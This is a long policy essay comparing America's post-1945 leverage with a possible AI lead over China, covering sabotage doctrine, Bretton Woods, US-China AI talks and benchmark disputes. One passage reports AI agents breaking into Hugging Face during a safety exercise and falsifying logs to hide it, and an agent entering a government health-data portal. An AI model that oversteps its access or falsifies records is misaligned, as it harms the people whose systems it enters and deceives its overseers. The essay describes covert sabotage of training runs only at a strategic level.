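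China also has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have until 1949. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, would give its owner only limited leverage over a nuclear-armed state. An invasion would be far too dangerous, and the target could answer threats over vital matters with nuclear threats of its own. If he is right that AI will not defeat nuclear deterrence, China would still have that protection if it refused a deal, however much economic pressure it faced.

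China is behind in AI but well established. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a US House committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed the American ones by "several months or more". Chinese laboratories have less money and fewer good chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Rogelberg puts American private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion, more than 23 times China's. But that comparison leaves out government money, and China has set up a $138 billion national venture capital fund that has robotics among its key targets.

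American leverage over China depends mostly on what China still needs from abroad. The American company Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41 per cent of it. Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's best, and Chinese factories struggle to make advanced chips in quantity because they cannot buy the most advanced Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuits. China is working hard to end this dependence. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of such a machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

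China's leaders may also not think they are in the contest Aschenbrenner describes. Chan says Chinese policymakers are aiming less at AGI than at getting AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. If so, they might see an American lead in frontier models, the most capable ones, as an ordinary commercial disadvantage. They might then reject an American negotiator's claim that they had lost the race.

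### Waiting, catching up and building a bloc

A rival that has not been devastated by war can take its time, because it does not urgently need food and credit as a ruined country does. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China lets the Americans reach AGI first, obtains the results through espionage, and expects to be better at using them. A government following this strategy would not want to disrupt American laboratories, because it would be relying on their research.

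This works only if a country can safely come second. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a country could do so if AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, because other states could then keep up militarily. If superintelligence brought a sudden leap in military power, waiting would be a disaster. Whether China has a comfortable fallback or hardly any therefore depends on the same disputed question of how the technology will develop.

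China could also try to catch up, and it is already well into the effort. Chan describes Chinese laboratories making up for their lack of chips with more efficient model designs, less precise arithmetic, and distillation. He thinks distillation does not fully explain their progress. He also thinks American export controls slowed China in the short run but set off a national effort to replace foreign chips, which may speed up its chip industry in the long run. If that is right, the main American tool for weakening China's position today could strengthen it later, and the United States would do better to bargain soon.

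The rival might also form its own bloc. After the Soviet Union and the governments of Eastern Europe rejected Marshall aid, they set up their own economic organisation, Comecon, which in Harrison's view diverted more trade than it created. China has better things to offer than the Soviet Union did. Many of its leading models are free to download and adapt, and Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese companies are selling cloud services in emerging markets, and developers from Japan to Africa are building on Chinese models. This is still a long way from a bloc, because a company can use Chinese models without siding with China. Airbnb's customer service system, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model. But widespread use of Chinese models would make it harder for the United States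 to isolate China for refusing an agreement.

### Sabotaging the leader

An intact rival can also attack the leader's project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers can already do this to one another, and calls the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival would rather disable the leader's project than wait. If the leader builds a superintelligence and controls it, the rival is at the leader's mercy, and if the leader loses control of it, everyone is in danger. The paper also argues that disabling the project would be fairly easy. Any state that tries to gain dominance through AI should therefore expect its rivals to stop it, and once every state understands this, none has much reason to try.

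A rival would begin by spying on the developer. It might then bribe or blackmail an insider to tamper with the training data, or have hackers secretly spoil a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missile strikes on the data centre, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

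The leader could try to protect itself by building its data centres underground. Construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding more chips later would be even harder. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise the project, and a rival would have years to sabotage the construction.

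Aschenbrenner also worries about sabotage, but he treats it as a reason for the United States to offer a deal once it is clearly winning. Under the MAIM argument, the rival would attack earlier, before the United States had a decisive advantage to bargain with. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of those who favour a race. If superintelligence would give its first owner decisive military superiority, a rational rival that knew this would have strong grounds to strike first, perhaps believing it could keep the war limited. They allow three exceptions: the rival might not understand the stakes, the leader might keep the project secret, or the rival might think it could win the race. The third exception is a problem for anyone who wants a large lead, because a rival that hopes to win a close race has a reason not to attack, and a "healthy lead" of two years would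 remove that hope.

Detection is an obvious difficulty with the MAIM argument. Mueller expects outsiders to find progress towards AGI hard to monitor precisely. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project this large probably could not stay secret, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unpatched flaw in a phone or in office messaging software would be enough to spy on most AI companies. These replies show that a rival would know the project existed, but not that it would know when to act. A huge data centre looks much the same from outside whether its owners are a month or five years from superintelligence, and a rival that guessed wrong could attack for no reason or too late.

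Covert sabotage could pass for an ordinary fault because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, training runs are already unpredictable. That helps the attacker avoid retaliation, but a developer who blames bad luck has not learned to fear the next attack. This is a problem for their theory of deterrence, which depends on each side's willingness to attack being common knowledge.

The risk of escalation is the objection that would matter most to a head of government. Mueller writes that small wars can turn into big ones, and that the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals should discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. He is less confident that they would discourage small, deniable attacks, which cost little and may not provoke much of a response. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on what each level of attack means, and to build large data centres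 far from cities. Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to agree on rules for sabotaging each other, although the United States and the Soviet Union did agree in 1972 to limit their missile defences and so remain vulnerable to each other's missiles.

The last objection is that the American AI industry is too big and too spread out to disable. Mueller thinks its several leading companies and many data centres already make it hard to attack effectively. The MAIM answer is that a rival need only spoil the project that threatens it, or could threaten something else that the United States values. This is reasonable if there is one large project, like the Manhattan Project, but less convincing if three or four companies are within a few months of each other, since a rival would have to stop all of them and keep stopping them.

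These objections make claims of a stable balance like the nuclear one look premature, but sabotage can affect bargaining even if it is unreliable. If the chance of catching up falls to 10 per cent for the intact state that expects domination if it stays behind, the least that state will accept is 17. If it could also sabotage the leader with an even chance of success, the attempt would be worth 25 on average, because success would restore a level contest, worth 50, and failure would bring a disastrous war, worth 0. The leader would then have to offer at least 25. Sabotage would be foolish for the state in the third row of the table, which already holds out for 52. The option matters most to a rival that is losing badly and expects to suffer for it, which is the position Aschenbrenner hopes China will be in.

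Sabotage could lead to an agreement in another way. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states that want to keep building better AI to accept inspection so that their rivals won't sabotage them. Each country in such a settlement could hurt the other, and the follower would have about as much leverage as the leader.

### The Soviet Union was ruined and still refused

The Soviet Union refused the main American offers, even though it had lost a quarter of its national wealth and a larger share of its people than any other great power in the table. Britain, which had lost only 5 per cent of its wealth, signed the loan agreement. These cases are evidence against the idea that devastation makes states more willing to agree.

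Dependence on the United States explains who gave way better than the amount of war damage does. Britain could not do without American dollars. The Soviet Union was much poorer, but Stalin could make his people bear the shortages, and American terms threatened his control at home. In the model, the war worsened the Soviet fallback, but Stalin still valued it more than the American offers.

An AI leader would lack the leverage that comes from a rival's devastation, but that leverage did not work on the Soviet Union, the chief rival in 1945, which weakens the contrast between 1945 and the present. An undamaged Soviet Union might have been more stubborn still, but we can't test this with a single case. Either way, a better measure of American leverage over China is how much China needs something that it can get only from the United States and its allies. At the moment that means advanced chips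 and the machines for making them. China's need for these is real but narrower than Britain's need for dollars was, and China has been reducing it.

### What an intact rival has to lose

China's strength also gives it reasons to agree to a settlement. A rich trading country has more to lose from war or a collapse of trade than a country that has already lost most of what it had. China could also contribute much more to a settlement. A bankrupt country's promise not to build dangerous AI would mean little, because it could not build any. China trains powerful models and gives many of them away, so rules that left it out would leave many powerful models unregulated.

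Some of the benefits would go to both sides. Fearon suggests that the United States and China may come to share an interest in keeping AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, much as the superpowers came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He warns that the work would be much harder to monitor and that open scientific access has large benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar case for tracking AI chips to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. In the model, shared benefits like these raise the value of the offer without the leader having to give up anything to provide them. An intact state might therefore accept terms worth 52 to it while the leader gives up much less than 52.

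Trade gives China a reason to sign only if refusing would put that trade at risk. If trade would continue anyway, the income from it makes refusing easier. The United States could threaten to cut trade off, but American companies and consumers would suffer too, and China would have another reason to become self-sufficient. According to Mueller, rewards work best when the benefits keep coming and depend on continued good behaviour. The United States would have to offer China something it does not already have, and be able to stop supplying it.

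## Would allies, plans and a government in control be ready, as in 1945?

Much of the post-war order was drafted before the war ended. Delegates from 44 countries drew up the charters of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in July 1944, and delegates signed the Charter of the United Nations in June 1945, while Japan was still fighting. The United States began negotiating the peace while its allies needed supplies to survive, so its officials had finished texts when the war ended. A government that gained an AI lead today would have defence allies but no agreed plan, and private companies would own the systems that put it ahead.

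### From the Atlantic Charter to Bretton Woods

The monetary side of the settlement goes back to August 1941, four months before the United States entered the war. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met off Newfoundland and issued the Atlantic Charter, a short statement of aims for the peace. Its fourth point promised all states access "on equal terms" to trade and raw materials. Churchill added the words "with due respect for their existing obligations" to protect imperial preference, under which Britain and its Empire charged lower tariffs on each other's goods.

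The Americans returned to the subject through Lend-Lease. They did not expect Britain to pay cash for its supplies, so they asked for a promise about postwar trade. In Article VII of the Lend-Lease agreement of February 1942, the two governments agreed to work towards "the elimination of all forms of discriminatory treatment in international commerce" and towards lower tariffs, and to start talks on how to do it. Keynes had been furious when he saw an early draft. The British signed only after Roosevelt assured Churchill that he was not asking Britain to trade imperial preference for aid.

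When Britain most needed American help, it accepted a duty to negotiate under Article VII. The article left all the details of how a new monetary system would work for later.

Two officials were already working on those details. Keynes, who was advising the British Treasury, wrote his first draft in September 1941. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury started in December, a week after the attack on Pearl Harbor, at the Treasury Secretary's request. Both men wanted steady exchange rates and a common pool from which a country short of foreign money could borrow instead of cutting imports or devaluing, but they disagreed about who would bear the cost.

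| | Keynes's clearing union | White's stabilisation fund |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Overdrafts in a new international unit, the bancor | Gold and currencies that members pay in |
| Limit on what the United States might have to lend | Roughly the sum of other members' overdrafts | Its own subscription |
| Who must correct an imbalance | Countries with surpluses as well as those with deficits | Mainly countries with deficits |

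The two governments exchanged drafts in 1942, published them in April 1943 and argued over them in Washington that autumn. The result was much closer to White's plan, since the United States would put in most of the usable money. Britain won some concessions, including a transitional period of several years in which members could keep their currency controls. British and American experts published a joint statement in April 1944. When the 44 delegations met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, they had an agreed outline to work from, and they finished in three weeks. White chaired the commission on the Fund, and Keynes chaired the one on the Bank.

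This preparation still left much unsettled. The American loan of 1945 took away most of Britain's transitional period, which led to the failed attempt to make sterling convertible in 1947. In 1948 negotiators completed a charter for an International Trade Organization, which would have carried out the trade half of Article VII, but Congress never approved it. The Soviet delegates at Bretton Woods negotiated a larger quota in the Fund, but their government did not join.

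### What the alliance supplied

The United Nations grew out of the alliance even more directly. On 1 January 1942, 26 governments signed the Declaration by United Nations, which endorsed the Atlantic Charter and committed them not to make a separate peace. In Washington in the autumn of 1944, American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted a structure for a permanent organisation. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the voting rules, including the veto, at Yalta in February 1945. Most of the countries that came to San Francisco that April had earned their invitations by declaring war on Germany or Japan.

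A common enemy gave these governments a reason to put off their quarrels. Their officials also got used to working together during the war. British and American commanders planned jointly through the Combined Chiefs of Staff, and combined boards shared out shipping and raw materials. By July 1944 the two countries' Treasury teams had been arguing over each other's drafts for two years, and knew which points the other side would give up. Britain also owed the United States for wartime supplies, and Washington could offer to write off most of the debt, as it did in December 1945.

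The Soviet Union belonged to the same alliance and took part in both sets of negotiations. It joined the United Nations, where it had a veto, and refused to join the Bretton Woods institutions, where it would have had none. Four years of fighting the same enemy did not get Stalin to accept rules he couldn't block. The alliance helped most with relations among countries that were going to stay friends, so the lack of an alliance with China may be a smaller handicap than it appears.

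### No plan for the bomb

None of this planning covered atomic weapons. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter three weeks before the first atomic test, and hardly any of them knew about the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had a chance to prepare in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged both of them to tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was ready, as a step towards international control. They rejected the idea in a written agreement that September.

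As a result, American officials had to design international control after Hiroshima, and the Baruch Plan came to the Soviet Union from a rival that had hidden the atomic project from it, though Stalin knew of the project through his spies. Late planning can't fully explain the plan's failure, because earlier work would not have removed the conflict between inspection and Soviet secrecy. Still, atomic energy was the subject in 1945 that most resembles AI, and the one nobody had prepared for.

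People have done more to prepare for AI than anyone had done about the bomb by 1944. Researchers have published draft treaties, and the American and Chinese governments are talking about the technology in public. But neither government has proposed anything like the Keynes or White drafts for the postwar monetary system.

### Allies with a veto

In one respect the United States is better placed than it was in 1941, when it had hardly any formal allies. It now has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, and it depends on some of these countries for AI chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines. South Korean firms lead in the high-speed memory that AI chips use, and Japanese firms supply many of the specialised chemicals and tools needed to make them. Taiwan, a close partner with no US defence treaty, manufactures most of the world's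 best chips.

A settlement that relied on counting chips, or on supplying and withholding them, would need the cooperation of all these governments. Any one of them could wreck it by selling to China on its own terms, so each has something close to a veto. The United States also depended on allies during the war. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, it could not use the atomic bomb against anyone without British consent, and much of the uranium came from the Belgian Congo. But Britain was nearly bankrupt and Belgium was occupied for most of the war, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are rich and have a lot of trade with China to lose.

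A coalition has begun to form. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, with partners including Japan, South Korea and Singapore. But other American policies treat partners as places from which technology could leak. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Four days later Donald Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

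Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states, all American partners, hope to be strong in some part of the AI supply chain to depend less on both Washington and Beijing. He doubts that many can succeed if the leading models keep needing huge amounts of money and electricity.

In Article VII, the United States asked a dependent ally in 1942 to promise to help write the rules. Washington could ask the same of countries that want its chips, for instance by requiring them to join a common system for tracking where chips go. These partners would then help design a settlement before China had to consider it. The present licensing rule restricts them but gives them no role in designing one.

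It would also require an American government that wanted international rules. Roosevelt's government sponsored such rules from 1941. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### The talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same, except that the American version uses "Super Intelligence" throughout where the Chinese version uses "AI", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence".

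*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue had already taken place that month, as part of the two countries' trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網, from Taiwan's United Daily News) gives 27 November as the date of the next exchange. It is unclear whether that meeting went ahead.

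Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that none of the written statements from the meeting mention this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Trump said he and Xi both thought some minimal safeguards would be good. When a reporter asked what they would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to a Czech news report, iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

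The incident channel has the same gap. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The Chinese side seems to know that such details have to be settled next. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November talks to cover what counts as a major risk, which events a country must report and how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't.

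The Atlantic Charter was vague, yet it led to Bretton Woods within three years, so it would be unfair to dismiss the talks with China for being vague. But the talks commit the United States and China only to exchanging views. By the end of 1941, American and British treasury officials were already drafting detailed plans, and a little over six months after the Charter their governments signed an obligation to negotiate a particular kind of agreement.

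Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump is more willing to approve talks because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. This is slight evidence that a lead helps diplomacy, though so far it has only helped to start a conversation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the lead is part of the difficulty. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that September's limited results may be nearly the most the relationship allows. In the earlier bargaining model, China still puts a high value on *p*, its chance of catching up.

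The talks also depend heavily on two people. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump has about two years left in office. A promise that depends on two leaders staying in power has the same weakness Ikenberry saw in Tsar Alexander's promises of 1815.

### A treaty written by researchers

The most detailed plans for an AI settlement come from outside government. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

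The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The main rule would limit the amount of computation that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would monitor the work.
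- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model freely.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

To enforce the limit, intelligence services and police forces would find the world's AI chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would move these chips into monitored buildings and track new ones from the factory. It would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, since better algorithms would let a developer do more with the permitted computation. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and members would disrupt a dangerous project if they had to.

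Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful technology, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and surrender the American lead. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence would be more dangerous. They also think a halt would have to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they think another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

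Aschenbrenner would have the United States keep its lead and use it to get China to sign an agreement. The draft treaty, by contrast, gives the two countries equal seats on the council and requires both to stop at the same line, so the leader gains nothing from being ahead except, perhaps, some influence over where the line is.

Outsiders' drafts can shape policy, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report did. But White worked for a minister who could take his plan to the president, while the researchers who wrote this draft have no authority to offer China anything. Nobody has bargained over their numbers, which they expect negotiators to change. The companies, armed forces and legislators who would bear the plan's burdens have not agreed to do so. Above all, no Chinese official has answered with a draft, whereas Washington learned what Britain could not accept by reading Keynes's draft and arguing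 with him.

The researchers say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They argue for writing it anyway, so that leaders have a draft ready if a crisis changes their minds. The history of Bretton Woods supports this argument, as long as someone keeps the draft up to date. The researchers thought their plan would work if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that better algorithms or a wider spread of chips could make it fail later. Keynes and White did not have this problem, because the mechanics of exchange rates changed little while they argued.

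### Who can make promises about American AI?

The American government owned the atomic bombs that Baruch said the United States would eventually hand over. The army ran the Manhattan Project, and companies such as DuPont built and operated plants for it under contract. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave a civilian commission control of the whole program.

With AI, the money and the knowledge are in private hands. Segal reports that Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He adds that the leading laboratories understand their models better than regulators do. An American negotiator might not know what the country could do with AI, let alone be able to promise that it would stop.

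The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which came to a head in early 2026, shows how far the government's power extends. The two disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can cut a supplier out of military work. At the time, American forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations against Iran. The government could punish the company, but losing military customers does not stop a company from training its next model, and the government had come to rely on a product it did not own and could not easily replace.

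A related weakness of the White House's September 2026 accord with leading AI companies is that it is voluntary. An American president could tell China what the companies had promised but could not guarantee that they would do it, and a Chinese negotiator would want to know what happens if one of them backs out.

Some promises are within the government's power. It decides how its own armed forces use AI, so Trump can make a commitment about human control of weapons, although he would need to define it. It can also license exports. But a promise to limit training, report accidents or admit foreign inspectors would depend on the companies, and the government would need the legal power to compel them. Even the incident channel would depend on companies, because each government would have to learn of an incident before it could warn the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy,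 told VOA that both countries would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents at home.

Congress could grant this power, as it did for atomic energy in 1946, so private ownership makes a settlement slower and harder but not impossible. The companies would lobby to protect the large sums they had at stake. Individual states might act sooner. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the federal government might be slow to cooperate and that California could try things out first. Beijing may find it useful to have somebody in America willing to talk, but California cannot sign a treaty with it.

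China has less of this problem. Segal thinks Chinese companies and the state do not always want the same things, but that there is little doubt the Communist Party is in command. The Party could probably make Chinese laboratories stop, though outsiders would find it harder to see whether they had. Ikenberry thought democracies had the advantage in making commitments because foreigners can watch them decide, and that is still true of the United States. But his argument assumes that a democratic government can carry out what it has openly decided, and the United States would need new laws to do that in AI.

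### Could a shared danger replace a common enemy?

People who hope for cooperation can reply that the danger from AI could bring rivals together, as Hitler did in 1941. Events in 2026 have made this more plausible. Nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health data. Accidents of this sort were still theoretical when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the danger would be hard to recognise.

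American and Chinese officials now talk about AI's risks. Bessent has said that future discussions could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Triolo expects that one likely reason to use the new channel would be an agent breaking into websites in either country.

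But the same officials cite the danger as a reason to stay ahead. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter harmful Chinese uses of AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after he returned from Shenzhen, he said that the two countries could develop safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Some American politicians go much further, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives who wants Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. But she is not in the administration, which has responded to the incidents by improving communication with China while leaving American companies' training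 unrestricted.

Germany united the United States and the Soviet Union more effectively than the danger from AI would unite the United States and China, because Germany was an outside enemy. Every American tank sent to the Soviet Union helped defeat that enemy, so each ally gained from the other's strength. The danger from AI comes from the laboratories that each country is counting on to win. To reduce it, each government has to restrain its own companies and trust that the other is doing the same. An accident could also drive the two countries apart. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, and Washington might struggle to prove which it was.

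A shared danger does have one advantage over a common enemy as a reason to stay allied, because nobody can defeat it. The alliance with the Soviet Union broke down soon after Germany's defeat, whereas the danger from AI would remain after the first agreement and would probably be growing.

The better precedent may be the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, and agreed to stop most nuclear tests that August. Fear of a common disaster persuaded two enemies to accept limits without an alliance or much trust. But by then each could do terrible damage to the other, and the American nuclear monopoly had been gone for 14 years. If AI follows this pattern, fear could bring the United States and China to an agreement, but the American lead would contribute little to it.

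## Would an AI lead be as visible and as broad as America's was?

A rival will make concessions to an AI leader only if it believes that the lead exists and that it matters outside AI. An American president who claimed an AI lead today would first have to prove it. In 1945, the United States hardly had to persuade anyone that it was ahead or that its lead mattered. *The Cold War Boom, 1946-1960*, from the American Social History Project, quotes Winston Churchill as saying that August, "America at this moment stands at the summit of the world."

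### Why hidden strength makes agreement harder

Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence, gave the standard account of this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly, two governments that could foresee how a war would end would both do better by agreeing to that outcome without fighting, and Fearon asks what stops them.

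In his example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each values fighting at $30, and both would accept any split that gives each at least $30. If each is certain that it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. With these costs, the two sides can disagree somewhat and still reach a deal, as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 140 per cent.

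Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information would reach the same estimate of their chances in a war. If they disagree, one of them must know something that the other doesn't. They could tell each other what they know, but each wants good terms, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength. It may also have a reason to hide its strength, if revealing it would help the enemy prepare. Announcements alone are therefore worthless as evidence, since a weak state would make them too. To be believed, a state has to do something that a weaker one would find too costly or risky, such as mobilising its army.

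Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, because Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. Japan was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but it could not convince the Russians of its strength without revealing its war plan, which would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war.

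*War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so hidden strength can prevent an agreement but doesn't always do so. Without an agreement on AI, the two countries could also just keep competing rather than go to war.

### What everyone could see in 1945

The United States had mobilised an army of twelve million and paid for or equipped another twelve million Allied troops. It had the world's largest navy and air force. It held about two-thirds of the available gold reserves, according to the National WWII Museum's *Great Responsibilities and New Global Power*. Foreign governments could see this strength for themselves, since many had fought alongside American troops and fed their people on American grain.

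The atomic bomb was the one part of American strength that had been secret, and the bombing of Hiroshima made it public in a day. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014) says that news of the bombing stunned the world. People could grasp what one aircraft had done to a city without understanding nuclear physics or trusting an American test report.

The United States kept the number of its bombs secret. As late as 1949 Brien McMahon, the senator chiefly responsible for the Atomic Energy Act, complained in a speech that only a few officials knew whether the country had five, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). This secrecy probably helped Washington while the stockpile was tiny, because a rival had to allow for a large one.

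The Soviet Union did not give way even after Hiroshima demonstrated American strength so clearly. Stalin took the bombing as an anti-Soviet act that upset the balance of power, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Hiroshima proved that the United States had the bomb and would use it on Japan, but not that it would use it on the Soviet Union in peacetime. Fearon points out that bargaining can fail because states disagree about one side's willingness to fight, even when they agree about its strength. A state leading in AI would face the same doubts about its willingness, and would find it harder to show its strength than the United States did in 1945.

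### Measuring a lead in AI

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared on 17 July that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." In tests by the evaluator Arena, Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see.

Six days later, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published a very different result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to write attacks exploiting 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code. The best models reached it in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while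 the best American models got to step 28.5.

Both findings may be right, since designing web pages and breaking into computers are different skills. But an official in Beijing who wanted to believe that China had caught up could cite the first, and an official in Washington who wanted to believe it had not could cite the second.

A similar disagreement arose over DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April 2026. It was about two months behind the American frontier by DeepSeek's own figures, but about eight months behind according to an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the American testing body. The table shows some of CAISI's results, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison.

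| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

DeepSeek's report left out the last two tests, where its model did worst. CAISI's figure is more convincing to an outsider because CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results and keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot train their models on the questions. But CAISI is part of the American government, and nobody in Beijing can check a private test. Publishing the questions would let Chinese experts check them, but it would also let developers train on them, which would make the scores less meaningful.

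Other estimates from around the same time also differ. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has spent 35 years helping American companies build businesses in China, put the gap at two to three months. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for open models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

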